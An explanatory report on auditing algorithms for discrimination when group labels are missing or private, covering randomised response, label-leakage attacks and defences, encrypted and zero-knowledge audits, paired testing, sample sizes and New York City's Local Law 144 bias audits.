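The correction needs a randomised label from every new applicant. An applicant's chance of approval then depends on the group they report, which may be wrong because of a coin toss. A lender would find that hard to defend, so randomised labels are better suited to measuring discrimination than to deciding who gets a loan.

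Applicants who randomise their own answers don't have to trust the lender, as long as they do it only once. If the lender asked five times and applicants tossed the coins again each time, the majority answer would be right 90% of the time. A company that collects true answers and randomises them afterwards gives people no protection from the company. The auditor has to trust applicants to follow the instructions, because the correction fails if many of them always answer "A".

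Randomising doesn't solve the problem of refusals either, although it may persuade more people to answer. Mozannar and colleagues show that data from the people who answer gives a correct estimate of the equalized odds gap if, among people with the same group and actual outcome, whether someone answers is unrelated to the model's decision. A lender is more likely to meet this condition if it asks before it announces decisions.

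### Letting developers ask about the gap

Some institutions give the labels to a compliance team and keep them from the developers. The developers submit a model, and the compliance team tells them the model's gap between groups on a test set. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) shows that these answers can reveal the label of everyone in the test set, even though the developers receive only aggregate figures.

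A developer can learn one person's group by asking for a model's demographic parity gap twice. Suppose the test set contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the gap is A's approval rate minus B's. The developer asks for the gap, changes one person's decision from refusal to approval, and asks again. The gap grows by 0.11 percentage points (1/900) if the person belongs to A and falls by 1 percentage point (1/100) if the person belongs to B.

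If one group is small, developers can find everyone's label with far fewer questions than there are people. Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 people from the Adult data, about a tenth of them Black and the rest White. They made 40 variants of one model by adding small random amounts to its predictions, and the 40 gaps revealed everyone's race. The variants were about equally accurate, so a compliance team would have had no obvious reason for suspicion. With 1,000 people, 400 questions were enough. Reporting the size of the gap without its direction doesn't stop the attack, because developers can still sort people into two groups and need to know only one person's race to tell which group is which.

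The compliance team can prevent this by adding random noise to its answers. Here differential privacy applies to the answers and not to the labels, which the team still holds in full. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, sets the noise for the worst possible test set. That is one with only two people in the smaller group, where a single label can move the gap by about 50 points. Attribute-Conceal, the method that Hamman and colleagues propose, uses the actual group sizes. It also includes a safeguard, because noise fitted too closely to the data could itself give information away. For *m* questions about *n* people, the typical size of the noise is 6/ε times the larger of

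- *m*/(larger group + 1) + *m*/(smaller group)
- e^(−ε × (smaller group − 2)/6*m*) × (*m*/(*n* − 1) + *m*/2)

For a test set with 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and ε = 1, Attribute-Conceal's typical error for one question is 0.7 points, compared with 35 points for the Laplace mechanism. Attribute-Conceal's error rises to 3.3 points with five questions and to 188 points with forty, at which point the answers are useless. The method therefore suits a developer who checks a few finished models on a large test set, but not one who wants to compare dozens of candidates while tuning.

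Hamman and colleagues report much better results. For 40 questions about 100 people at ε = 5, they give an average error of 8 points for Attribute-Conceal and 66 for the Laplace mechanism. An attacker recovered race with 55% accuracy under Attribute-Conceal, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the method's formula implies typical noise of more than 1,000 points in this experiment. Either positive and negative errors cancelled in the average, or the experiment used less noise than the privacy guarantee requires. A compliance team should calculate the noise for its own group sizes before relying on these figures.

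A simpler precaution is also available: the compliance team can test models on people whose records the developers have never seen. This makes the attack much harder, because it relies on the developers knowing whose records are in the test set and how each model treats them. Hamman and colleagues warn that a separate test set may not represent the people the model was trained on, so the team has to choose it carefully.

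### Splitting labels between two parties

A compliance team belongs to the organisation it checks, and job applicants may not want their prospective employer to hold data on their ethnicity. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, developed an alternative with a European job platform that has more than 10 million candidates. An independent third party asks candidates for their group labels after they learn the result of their application. Answering is voluntary, and the employer takes no part in the collection.

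The researchers chose this design because consent that candidates give to an employer may not count as freely given. At the time, they saw consent as the only realistic basis for monitoring a system already in use. Article 4a now offers another basis, but its access conditions still make it hard for an employer to pass on labels it collected itself.

The third party doesn't keep a readable list either. As *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes, its service splits each label into two masked parts and gives them to separate parties, one of which is the employer. A simple version works like this:

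1. Code group B as 1 and group A as 0. For a candidate from B, draw a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and give it to the employer. The third party keeps 64, because 37 + 64 = 101, which leaves 1 when divided by 100.
2. For a candidate from A, the two parts might be 82 and 18, which add up to 100 and leave 0.
3. The employer adds up its parts (37 + 82 = 119), and the third party adds up its own (64 + 18 = 82).
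4. Together the totals make 201, which leaves 1. One of the two candidates belongs to B.

Each part is a random number that reveals nothing on its own. Repeating the sums separately for successful and rejected candidates gives each group's success rate. (A real system uses much larger numbers, so that the count can't exceed the range.) This is an example of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses the same approach to compare wages by sex and race across employers.

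The result is exact, which is why He and colleagues prefer this method to adding noise. Hiring decisions often involve few candidates, so the noise could be larger than the gap between groups. But the platform must still withhold exact totals for very small groups. Candidates have to trust the service that splits their answers and trust the two parties not to combine their parts. An outsider who doubts the result can't repeat the calculation unless both parties cooperate.

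### Computing on encrypted data

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train fair models with the protected attribute available only in encrypted form, and were the first to do so, according to Mozannar and colleagues. Other researchers soon pointed out that although encryption hides the labels during the calculation, the finished model can still reveal information about individuals. A gap between groups calculated on encrypted labels can also reveal such information, and is as useful to a developer with 40 similar models as one calculated openly.

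LinkedIn uses encrypted computation to measure how its ranking systems treat racial and ethnic groups in the United States. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the system. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, so the company combines their answers with BISG probabilities based on surname and location. Two teams take part. The Responsible AI team has the demographic data, and the product team has the ranking system's results:

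1. The Responsible AI team randomises the survey answers, combines them with the BISG probabilities and adjusts any probability that is close to certainty.
2. Both teams encrypt the members' identifiers with their own keys. The order of encryption doesn't affect the outcome, so they can match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts its results and sends them over. The Responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's group probability and adds up the products, all without decrypting anything.
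4. The product team decrypts only the totals. Both teams then delete the individual data.

Suppose three members have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 of belonging to a group, and the ranking system recommended the first and third. The encrypted total is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2. The probabilities add up to 1.4, so the group's estimated recommendation rate is 1.2/1.4, or 86%. This type of encryption allows addition, and multiplication by a known number, but not division, so the system calculates the two totals separately and divides them at the end.

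The randomising step can change most survey answers. With six racial and ethnic categories, an answer stays the same with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), which is only 37.5% at ε = ln 3. LinkedIn randomises answers so that nobody can work out a member's answer by comparing repeated measurements. It also requires legal approval and a minimum population for each measurement.

The encryption doesn't make the demographic estimates more accurate. Most of them rest on BISG, so the gaps LinkedIn measures can be too large or too small for the reasons that Chen and colleagues found in mortgage lending. The encryption does protect members against a curious employee or a leaked file, but both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust that they used the right data and reported every result. Airbnb and Meta both involve an outside organisation in their systems. Meta adds noise only to the totals,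 whereas LinkedIn randomises each survey answer first.

### Proving a result without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider verify a statement about secret data without learning anything else about the data. A bank could prove to an examiner that its model has a gap of 3 points without revealing the model or the applicants' records. The bank first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that hides the model and data but prevents the bank from swapping them later. It then produces a proof that the sealed model and data give the stated result, and the examiner's computer checks the proof.

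The bank still holds the labels, so these proofs protect them from the examiner and not from the bank. Their other purpose is to keep the model secret. What they establish depends on the system:

| | What it proves | About which data | What the examiner must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | The demographic parity gap on a sample | 32,768 real mortgage applications | That the bank sealed complete and accurate records |
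| Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap | The model and summary statistics about each group | That the statistics describe the model's actual users |
| OATH | The gap on a sample of decisions | About 7,600 decisions | An auditor who stays online and chooses which decisions to check |

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct of the three. It uses American mortgage applications from 2022, which include race and sex, and divides the sample into 32 batches. The proof for each batch took less than 4 seconds, and all 32 took about two minutes. The proved gap was within 0.3 points of the gap in the full test data. Proving how well the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes took longer, about 15 seconds per batch. Two simpler designs failed at this scale. One produced numbers too large for the proof system beyond a few thousand applications, and the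 other took too long to prepare.

A bank could cheat by sealing only the applications that make it look good. The proposed safeguard is to have a number from the examiner determine the sample. In the experiment, however, the number was fixed and public, and the system cannot yet prove that the bank drew the sample correctly. A valid proof can also give a wrong answer. The mortgage data contained a placeholder code that the system treated as a real value, which distorted the gap until it was removed. Similarly, a bank that recorded applicants in the wrong groups could produce a valid proof of a small gap.

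Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid proving individual predictions, which is slow for large models. They calculate a score that the gap cannot exceed, using only the model's weights and two statistics for each feature: the difference between the groups' averages, and the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. The statistics could come from a census, so a lender might not need its own customers' labels. For logistic regression the score is

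0.25 × |sum of (weight × difference in averages)| + 0.5 × sum of (|weight| × furthest distance)

On an ordinary laptop, the proof took 3 milliseconds for a logistic regression model trained on the Adult data, compared with 5.4 seconds for proving every prediction. For a neural network with 47 million parameters, it took 343 seconds. OATH, an earlier system that checks a sample of predictions, would need an estimated 343,000 seconds (about four days) for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

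The score is a poor guide to the gap. For example, if a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the groups' averages differ by 0.2, and the most unusual person is 3 units from their group's average, the score is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.1. That is 310 percentage points, when no gap can exceed 100. All 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had scores above 1. Two neural networks trained on the Adult data had gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 points but almost the same scores, 57.0 and 54.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design. Even so, an examiner who receives only a valid proof of such a score learns almost nothing about how the lender treats the two groups.

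The FairProof system proves a local property, roughly that the model treats similar people alike, but does not show how large the gap between groups is. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that FairProof's running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Zhang and colleagues put its limit at a network of about 130 parameters. Another system, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a developer followed a fairness rule when training a decision tree.

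Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The bank runs the audit inside a protected part of a processor, which certifies that it ran the agreed program. The calculation takes about as long as usual, and nobody has to design a special proof. But the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection of some Intel processors. Uddin and colleagues regard the choice as one of policy. Important parts of their own system exist only as a design, so trusted hardware seems more practical for a bank that wants to run a confidential audit soon.

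### What a debiased model's outputs reveal

All these arrangements protect the labels an organisation holds, but a model's predictions can still reveal someone's group, even if its developers never had any labels. Developers sometimes expect debiasing to prevent this, since outputs unrelated to race should reveal nothing about it.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *DIKAIOS*, tested how much a model's outputs reveal about a person's group. They assumed an attacker who can use the model and has the group labels of some similar people. The attacker runs those people's data through the model, learns how its scores differ between groups, and uses the pattern to guess the group of anyone whose score they see. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. For models trained without race or sex, one version of the attack identified race with a balanced accuracy of 60% on the Adult data,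 62% on COMPAS and 80% on law student records, and sex with 67%, 56% and 53%.

Another version of the attack has an 83% accuracy in identifying race on the Adult data, which is misleading because about 90% of the people were White. The attack's other results match those of an attacker who labels 90% of people White at random.

The researchers then applied two debiasing methods that use group labels in training. The models passed an 80% fairness test, but the attack's success varied widely across datasets and minority sizes, with no consistent pattern. Debiasing may reduce what a model reveals, but a developer can't assume it will.

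A model can satisfy a fairness measure and still reveal people's groups, partly because the measure usually concerns decisions, while an attacker may see scores. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Group A's scores are all 0.4 or 0.6, group B's are all 0.1 or 0.9, and half of each group is approved. The demographic parity gap is zero, but anyone who sees an applicant's score can tell which group they belong to. A lender that shows outsiders only the decision avoids this leak.

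A model's decisions can also reveal information about a person's group because some fairness measures allow decisions to differ between groups. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B would repay a loan, and the model has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both groups. The equalized odds gap is zero, but the lender approves 74% of A and 26% of B. If the groups are the same size, an approved applicant has a 74% chance of belonging to A.

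Debiasing can create a different privacy risk. Aalmoes and colleagues cite research by Chang and Shokri, who found that models trained to meet fairness constraints were more likely to reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

An organisation that says its debiased model protects people's privacy should therefore test the claim by running an attack like this one on the outputs that outsiders will see. The test needs group labels for a sample of people. Without them, a developer can't measure what the model reveals about race or how large its racial gap is.

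## What an outside auditor can detect without group labels

Some ways of removing race or sex from a model hide discrimination without ending it, as critics often object, but others do not. To compare groups, an auditor needs each person's group and the system's decision, plus the actual outcome if the comparison concerns errors. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that their measure of equal error rates depends only on these three things. An auditor can therefore compare racial groups even if the model runs without anyone's race, as long as the auditor can get that information from another source.

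| What happened to the attribute | Can an auditor compare groups? | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer dropped it from the inputs | Yes, if someone else holds group labels | The option of changing the attribute and watching the output |
| The developer erased it from the model's internal representations | Yes, if someone else holds group labels | The model's internals as a source of evidence |
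| Nobody recorded it | Only with new labels or estimates | Every direct comparison |
| The organisation deleted it after debiasing | Only through totals it kept | New comparisons for the same people, and a check on the old ones |

### A health-care algorithm that never used race

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Such tools cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

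The hospital in the study had patients' self-reported race, so the researchers could compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the cost predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

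Both findings hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. A tool that predicts cost accurately therefore understates Black patients' needs. To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selection without this bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

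The 46.5% measures the disparity and does not predict what a better tool would achieve, because the swaps relied on information about illnesses that was not available to the tool in advance. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, miss this distinction when they write that a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%.

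The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost. Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over White patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The algorithm never took race as an input, and the manufacturer and researchers used race records only to find the problem and measure the improvement.

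Without those records, an auditor would have seen a tool that predicted costs well. Even an auditor who had data on race and costs, but not diagnoses, would have found little wrong when comparing the groups. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue from this case that auditors who accept a system's objective can certify an unequal policy, and that they should ask who chose the objective and what alternatives were considered. The case supports them, although an ordinary comparison between groups was enough to reveal the problem once the researchers had a separate measure of health. Methods that train for the worst-off group would probably have changed little, because the tool would still have been trained to predict cost.

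An auditor can't use a model's list of inputs to determine whether the model discriminates, either. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that adding the same feature can make one set of inputs fairer and another less fair.

### Why an unreadable attribute does not mean equal outcomes

Some developers use methods such as SAL to try to erase the protected attribute from a model's internal representation, the list of numbers on which it bases its decisions. They then test whether a simple model, called a probe, can learn to predict people's groups from the representation. An auditor with group labels doesn't need the probe and can compare decisions across groups directly. An auditor without labels may be tempted to accept the probe's failure to predict groups as evidence that the decisions are fair.

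A probe can miss group information that the model still uses. Suppose that after erasure, each of 400 applicants is represented by two numbers, each 1 or −1, with 100 applicants for each combination. Group A has (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average zero on both numbers, so logistic regression, a common choice of probe, gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to A. But a lender that approves applicants whose two numbers add up to more than 1 would approve half of group A and nobody from group B.

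*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters to study models that choose among several outcomes. A model that assigned applicants to four loan products could give each cluster its own product, which would reveal each applicant's group exactly. For yes-or-no decisions, however, the paper proves that the decision reveals almost nothing about the group if the probe finds almost nothing. But the proof assumes a probe that must guess a group for each person. Such a probe would have detected the problem in the example, because guessing "A" for approved applicants and "B" for the rest is right 75% of the time.

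If a representation contained no information about group membership, decisions based on it would have no demographic parity gap. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) prove this for balanced datasets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, and note that zero leakage is hard to achieve. Error rates could still differ between groups, because a lender can approve both at the same rate but judge applicants less accurately in one.

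Experiments support the theory. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested a range of debiasing methods on tweet sentiment classification and profession prediction. For each model, they measured how well an attacker could recover the protected attribute from the representation and how much true-positive rates differed between groups. They found no correlation between the two measures. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, conclude that a language model's results on tests for stereotyped associations, such as a link between one sex and prestigious job titles, can be independent of its performance across groups.

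A successful erasure also applies only to the population on which the developer tested it. Suppose a vendor's representation sorts applicants from groups A and B into two types, with half of each group in each type, and a bank approves only the first type. The demographic parity gap is zero. At a branch where 70% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants are of the first type, the same model has a gap of 30 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues prove that every fixed representation has this problem unless it makes all decisions identical. They also prove that, when groups differ in their rates of success, no representation can guarantee equal error rates for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions for both. A bank that has a vendor's certificate of erasure therefore still needs an audit of its own decisions.

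### Labels that nobody recorded, and labels that someone deleted

If nobody recorded the protected attribute, an outside auditor often lacks other data too. Ramineni and colleagues describe auditors who can see a bank's loan predictions but get no data from the bank, because privacy rules often prevent it from sharing any. Even a proxy estimate then requires an outside source that links the protected attribute to the model's inputs. The auditor's other options are to ask people which group they belong to or to run the paired tests described below.

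An organisation that debiased its model using ethnicity labels may have to delete them afterwards, as Article 4a requires in the EU. It can keep totals that identify no one, but these may not be enough for an auditor to detect discrimination. Suppose the hospital in the health-care study had kept each racial group's average cost at each score and then deleted its race records. An auditor could have recalculated the cost comparison, which looked fair. But no one could have compared how ill the groups were at each score, because that requires linking each patient's race to their diagnoses.

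From the retained totals, an auditor can calculate results only for the groups the organisation counted before it deleted the labels. If it counted by race and by sex separately, the auditor can't calculate a result for Black women. New labels from later applicants would show how the current model treats those applicants, but would not confirm that the original debiasing worked.

### Paired testing

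An auditor can use paired testing to look for one kind of discrimination without any real applicant's group label. The auditor writes a realistic application, makes a copy that differs only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and submits both. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest testing online treatment recommendations with two patient profiles, one with a name common among Chinese Americans and the other with a name common among African Americans.

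Suppose an auditor sends a lender 500 pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The lender makes the same decision on both applications in 440 pairs, approves only the one with the A name in 45, and approves only the one with the B name in 15. The B name lowers the approval rate by 6 percentage points (30/500), with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the auditor had sent 500 A applications and 500 unrelated B applications, the margin would have been about 6 points, because the applicants' finances would have varied as well as their names. If the lender uses software that always gives the same output for the same input, a single mismatched pair proves that the name can change a decision, and the other pairs show how often it does.

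Paired tests can detect discrimination that doesn't show up in approval rates. If applicants from group B have stronger finances than those from group A, a lender could penalise names associated with group B and still approve both groups at the same rate. The tests suit systems that read CVs or letters, because names and other signals of group membership remain in the text after the developer has removed the attribute itself.

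Paired tests miss any disparity that doesn't come from the detail they vary. The lender in the earlier example decides by postcode and ignores names, so two applications from the same address would get the same decision, even though its approval rates differ by 18 points between groups. Paired tests would also have found no bias in the health-care tool, since race was not an input and the bias came from past spending. An auditor could vary the postcode as well and would find that it affects decisions, but would still need to know where each group lives to learn whether this harms one group more than another.

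Kusner and Loftus warn that experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. If changing the name doesn't change the decision, the auditor can rule out the name as a source of bias and little else. If the decision does change, the cause may be the age or social class that the name suggests, so an auditor should use several names for each group. Kusner and Loftus propose causal models, which set out how a protected attribute affects other variables, such as a person's job or address. An auditor could use such a model to estimate what the decision would have been if the person had always belonged to another group. However, several causal models can fit the same data, so the estimate depends partly on the auditor's assumptions.

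### Audits with reduced or altered data

An organisation that gives an auditor labelled data may first remove or alter some of it to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated the consequences. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance among 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They measured the gap between racial groups in the 30% of records they had held back, then reduced the quality of those records and measured the gap again. They also created a version of each case with a much larger gap. The simulated auditors always had correct group labels, so these results are a best case.

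At the lowest level of access, the auditor receives only a table for each group, counting the correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. Adding differential privacy noise to these counts only slightly reduced the accuracy of the auditor's estimates. With 1,000 people, the estimates were reliable at a privacy parameter ε of about 0.5, which typically changes each count by two people. With more than 5,000 people, they were reliable even at an ε of 0.05. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such tables in 2021 to examine a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

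At the next level, the auditor has individual records and can get the model's predictions. At the last level, the auditor has records but no predictions, and must build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings. The table shows how often the estimated gap fell within the 95% range calculated from the complete data, averaged over both datasets and both gap sizes.

| Change to the records | Auditor can query the model | Auditor must copy the model |
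|---|---|---|
| 70% of people removed at random | 68% | 68% |
| Least important feature removed | 54% | 25% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 32% | 25% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 2–3% | 2–4% |

An estimate outside the range can still lead to the right conclusion, and Zaccour and colleagues found serious misreadings unlikely when the records were complete and reasonably numerous, but more likely in small samples. When the parole model's true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. A rough calculation suggests that sampling error alone would cause this error in only about 1% and 5% of samples, respectively. The remaining errors presumably come from the researchers' repeated retraining and resampling.

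Removing features does no harm if the organisation supplies the predictions it made from the full records. It matters when the auditor runs the model on incomplete records, and an auditor without a full list of the model's inputs may not notice that any are missing. Missing features made large gaps between groups look smaller. Missing values did the same, and also made a gap appear where the groups were equal.

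Synthetic data was the least reliable substitute. It understated every real disparity, and records from one generator, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whatever the true gap was. An organisation could cite these results if it has to explain under Article 4a why synthetic data would not be adequate.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing noisy totals by default and also giving auditors individual records. The health-care study shows why both matter, since totals based on cost would not have revealed the problem.

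### Audits with few queries or little computing power

Some auditors can only submit cases to a system and observe the answers, and the owner may limit how many they submit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, treat this as a sequential test, in which the auditor gathers evidence query by query on whether the gap between groups exceeds a tolerated limit. The audit can stop early when the gap is large. Richer outputs, such as a score instead of only a decision, can greatly reduce the number of queries for some fairness measures, but they help little when the true gap is close to the limit. The auditor still has to know which group each submitted case represents.

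A person suing over discrimination may also have to show that a fairer model was possible. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main US employment discrimination statute, the claimant first demonstrates a disparity and the employer then shows that its practice meets a business need. The claimant must answer with a less discriminatory alternative that meets the need equally well, which few claimants could afford to build. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, offer a cheaper route:

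1. The claimant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and of its training set.
2. The claimant trains several small models with different penalties on the demographic parity gap, and plots each model's loss against its gap. The best combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier.
3. A formula fitted to this curve predicts the frontier for models as large as the employer's.
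4. If the predicted frontier shows a much smaller gap at the employer's level of loss, a fairer alternative probably exists.

As few as seven small models may be enough. The method reduces the computing power needed, but it still requires group labels. The proof covers models that use the group label as an input, and it assumes that the other inputs are unrelated to group. The lending example is the reverse, because the whole gap comes from postcode, which is related to group. Cen and colleagues report that the formula held in simulations that broke some of their assumptions, but these used only synthetic data. The method has not been tested on real disputes, and no one knows whether courts would accept the result.

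### What a labelled audit sample must contain

An auditor who wants to measure a disparity directly should ask for a sample with the following contents:

- A group label for each person, preferably self-reported, and a count of those who did not answer.
- The decision and score that the system actually produced, with the version of the model. Predictions recreated from partial records can be wrong.
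- The actual outcome where anyone knows it, and a separate measure of what the decision is meant to achieve, such as illness in the health-care study.
- People the system rejected as well as those it accepted, drawn at random from everyone it assessed.
- Enough members of the smallest group.

The last requirement depends on the smallest gap that the auditor wants to detect. By convention, an audit should have an 80% chance of finding a gap of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of people needed from the smaller group is then about

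7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + smaller group ÷ larger group) / gap²

where *p* is the approval rate and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the two chances. For a 5-point gap around an approval rate of 50%, with a smaller group that makes up 10% of the sample, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 × (1 + 1/9) / 0.05² = 871 people. The whole sample is ten times as large.

| Gap to detect | Smaller group's share of the sample | People needed from it | Whole sample |
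|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 871 | 8,710 |
| 5 points | 2% | 800 | 40,000 |
| 5 points | 50% | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 10% | 218 | 2,180 |

An organisation that already holds labels can select equal numbers from each group, which reduces the sample needed to detect a 5-point gap from 8,710 people to 3,136. An auditor who has to ask people for their group can't select this way, and if only half of them answer, must approach about 17,400 to get 8,710 labels. Zaccour and colleagues consider audits of fewer than 1,000 people unreliable, but even 1,000 is too few when the smaller group makes up 10%, because the sample would contain 100 of its members and the margin of error would be about 10 points.

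Comparing error rates requires a larger sample. If 60% of applicants would repay, detecting a 5-point difference between true-positive rates near 50% requires about 1,450 members of the smaller group and 14,500 applicants in all. The lender also has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

These sample sizes are for detecting a gap. If an audit of this size finds no significant gap, it has not shown that the gap is below 5 points. To show that, the whole margin of error must lie below 5 points. If the true gap is 2 points, an auditor needs about 1,900 people from the smaller group, and 19,000 altogether, for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 5 points.

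## What an audit report must state when labels are incomplete

An auditor rarely gets a group label for everyone a system assessed. If the audit report gives only rates for the people with labels, its readers can't tell how many people lack labels or whether including them could change the result. In the earlier lending example, refusals to answer made an 18-point gap look like 1 point.

### What New York City requires

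New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers rely on heavily to decide whom to hire or promote. It took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), was the world's first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website.

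The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The selection rate is the share of a category's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, but readers often compare the results with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

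Two provisions deal with thin or missing data:

- The auditor must state how many people the calculations leave out because their category is unknown.
- The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants.

An auditor who follows the second provision hides little, because readers can calculate the ratio themselves. Such ratios are also unreliable. In DCWP's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, giving a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

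### How much the unknown category can change

The first provision gives readers a number but doesn't tell them what it means for the results. In DCWP's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants advance, and their impact ratio against White applicants is 0.84. Another 250 people have an unknown sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far such people could move a category's selection rate if they all belonged to it:

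- lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)
- highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

For Black applicants this gives 170/640 = 27% and 420/640 = 66%. If the White rate stays at 52%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. But it is unlikely that all 250 people are Black. If we assume instead that they have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of them would be Black and the ratio would be between 0.77 and 0.94, a range that still includes values below 0.8.

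The employer could narrow the range by publishing how many of the 250 advanced. It knows this number, but the rule does not require it to publish it. If the number were 120, the first range would shrink from 0.51–1.27 to 0.63–1.10, again with the White rate held fixed.

Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to the 116 audits, in 44 reports, that they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the category in question. Under the milder assumption, the figure was 28%.

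### Published audits and their enforcement

The same review found that many audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. One auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. The job was unclear in 62% of audits. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

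Few employers have published audits, and the published ones covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or disobeying the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's (DCWP's) enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *Local Law 144 Statistics*, a summary by the vendor AI Audits USA, reports that DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same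 group. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that conducts bias audits under the law, that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

The disclosure rule seems likely to stay as it is for now, since DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no change to it. Enforcement may become stricter. In a November note, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to be more aggressive in general, with a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

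### Disparities in particular jobs

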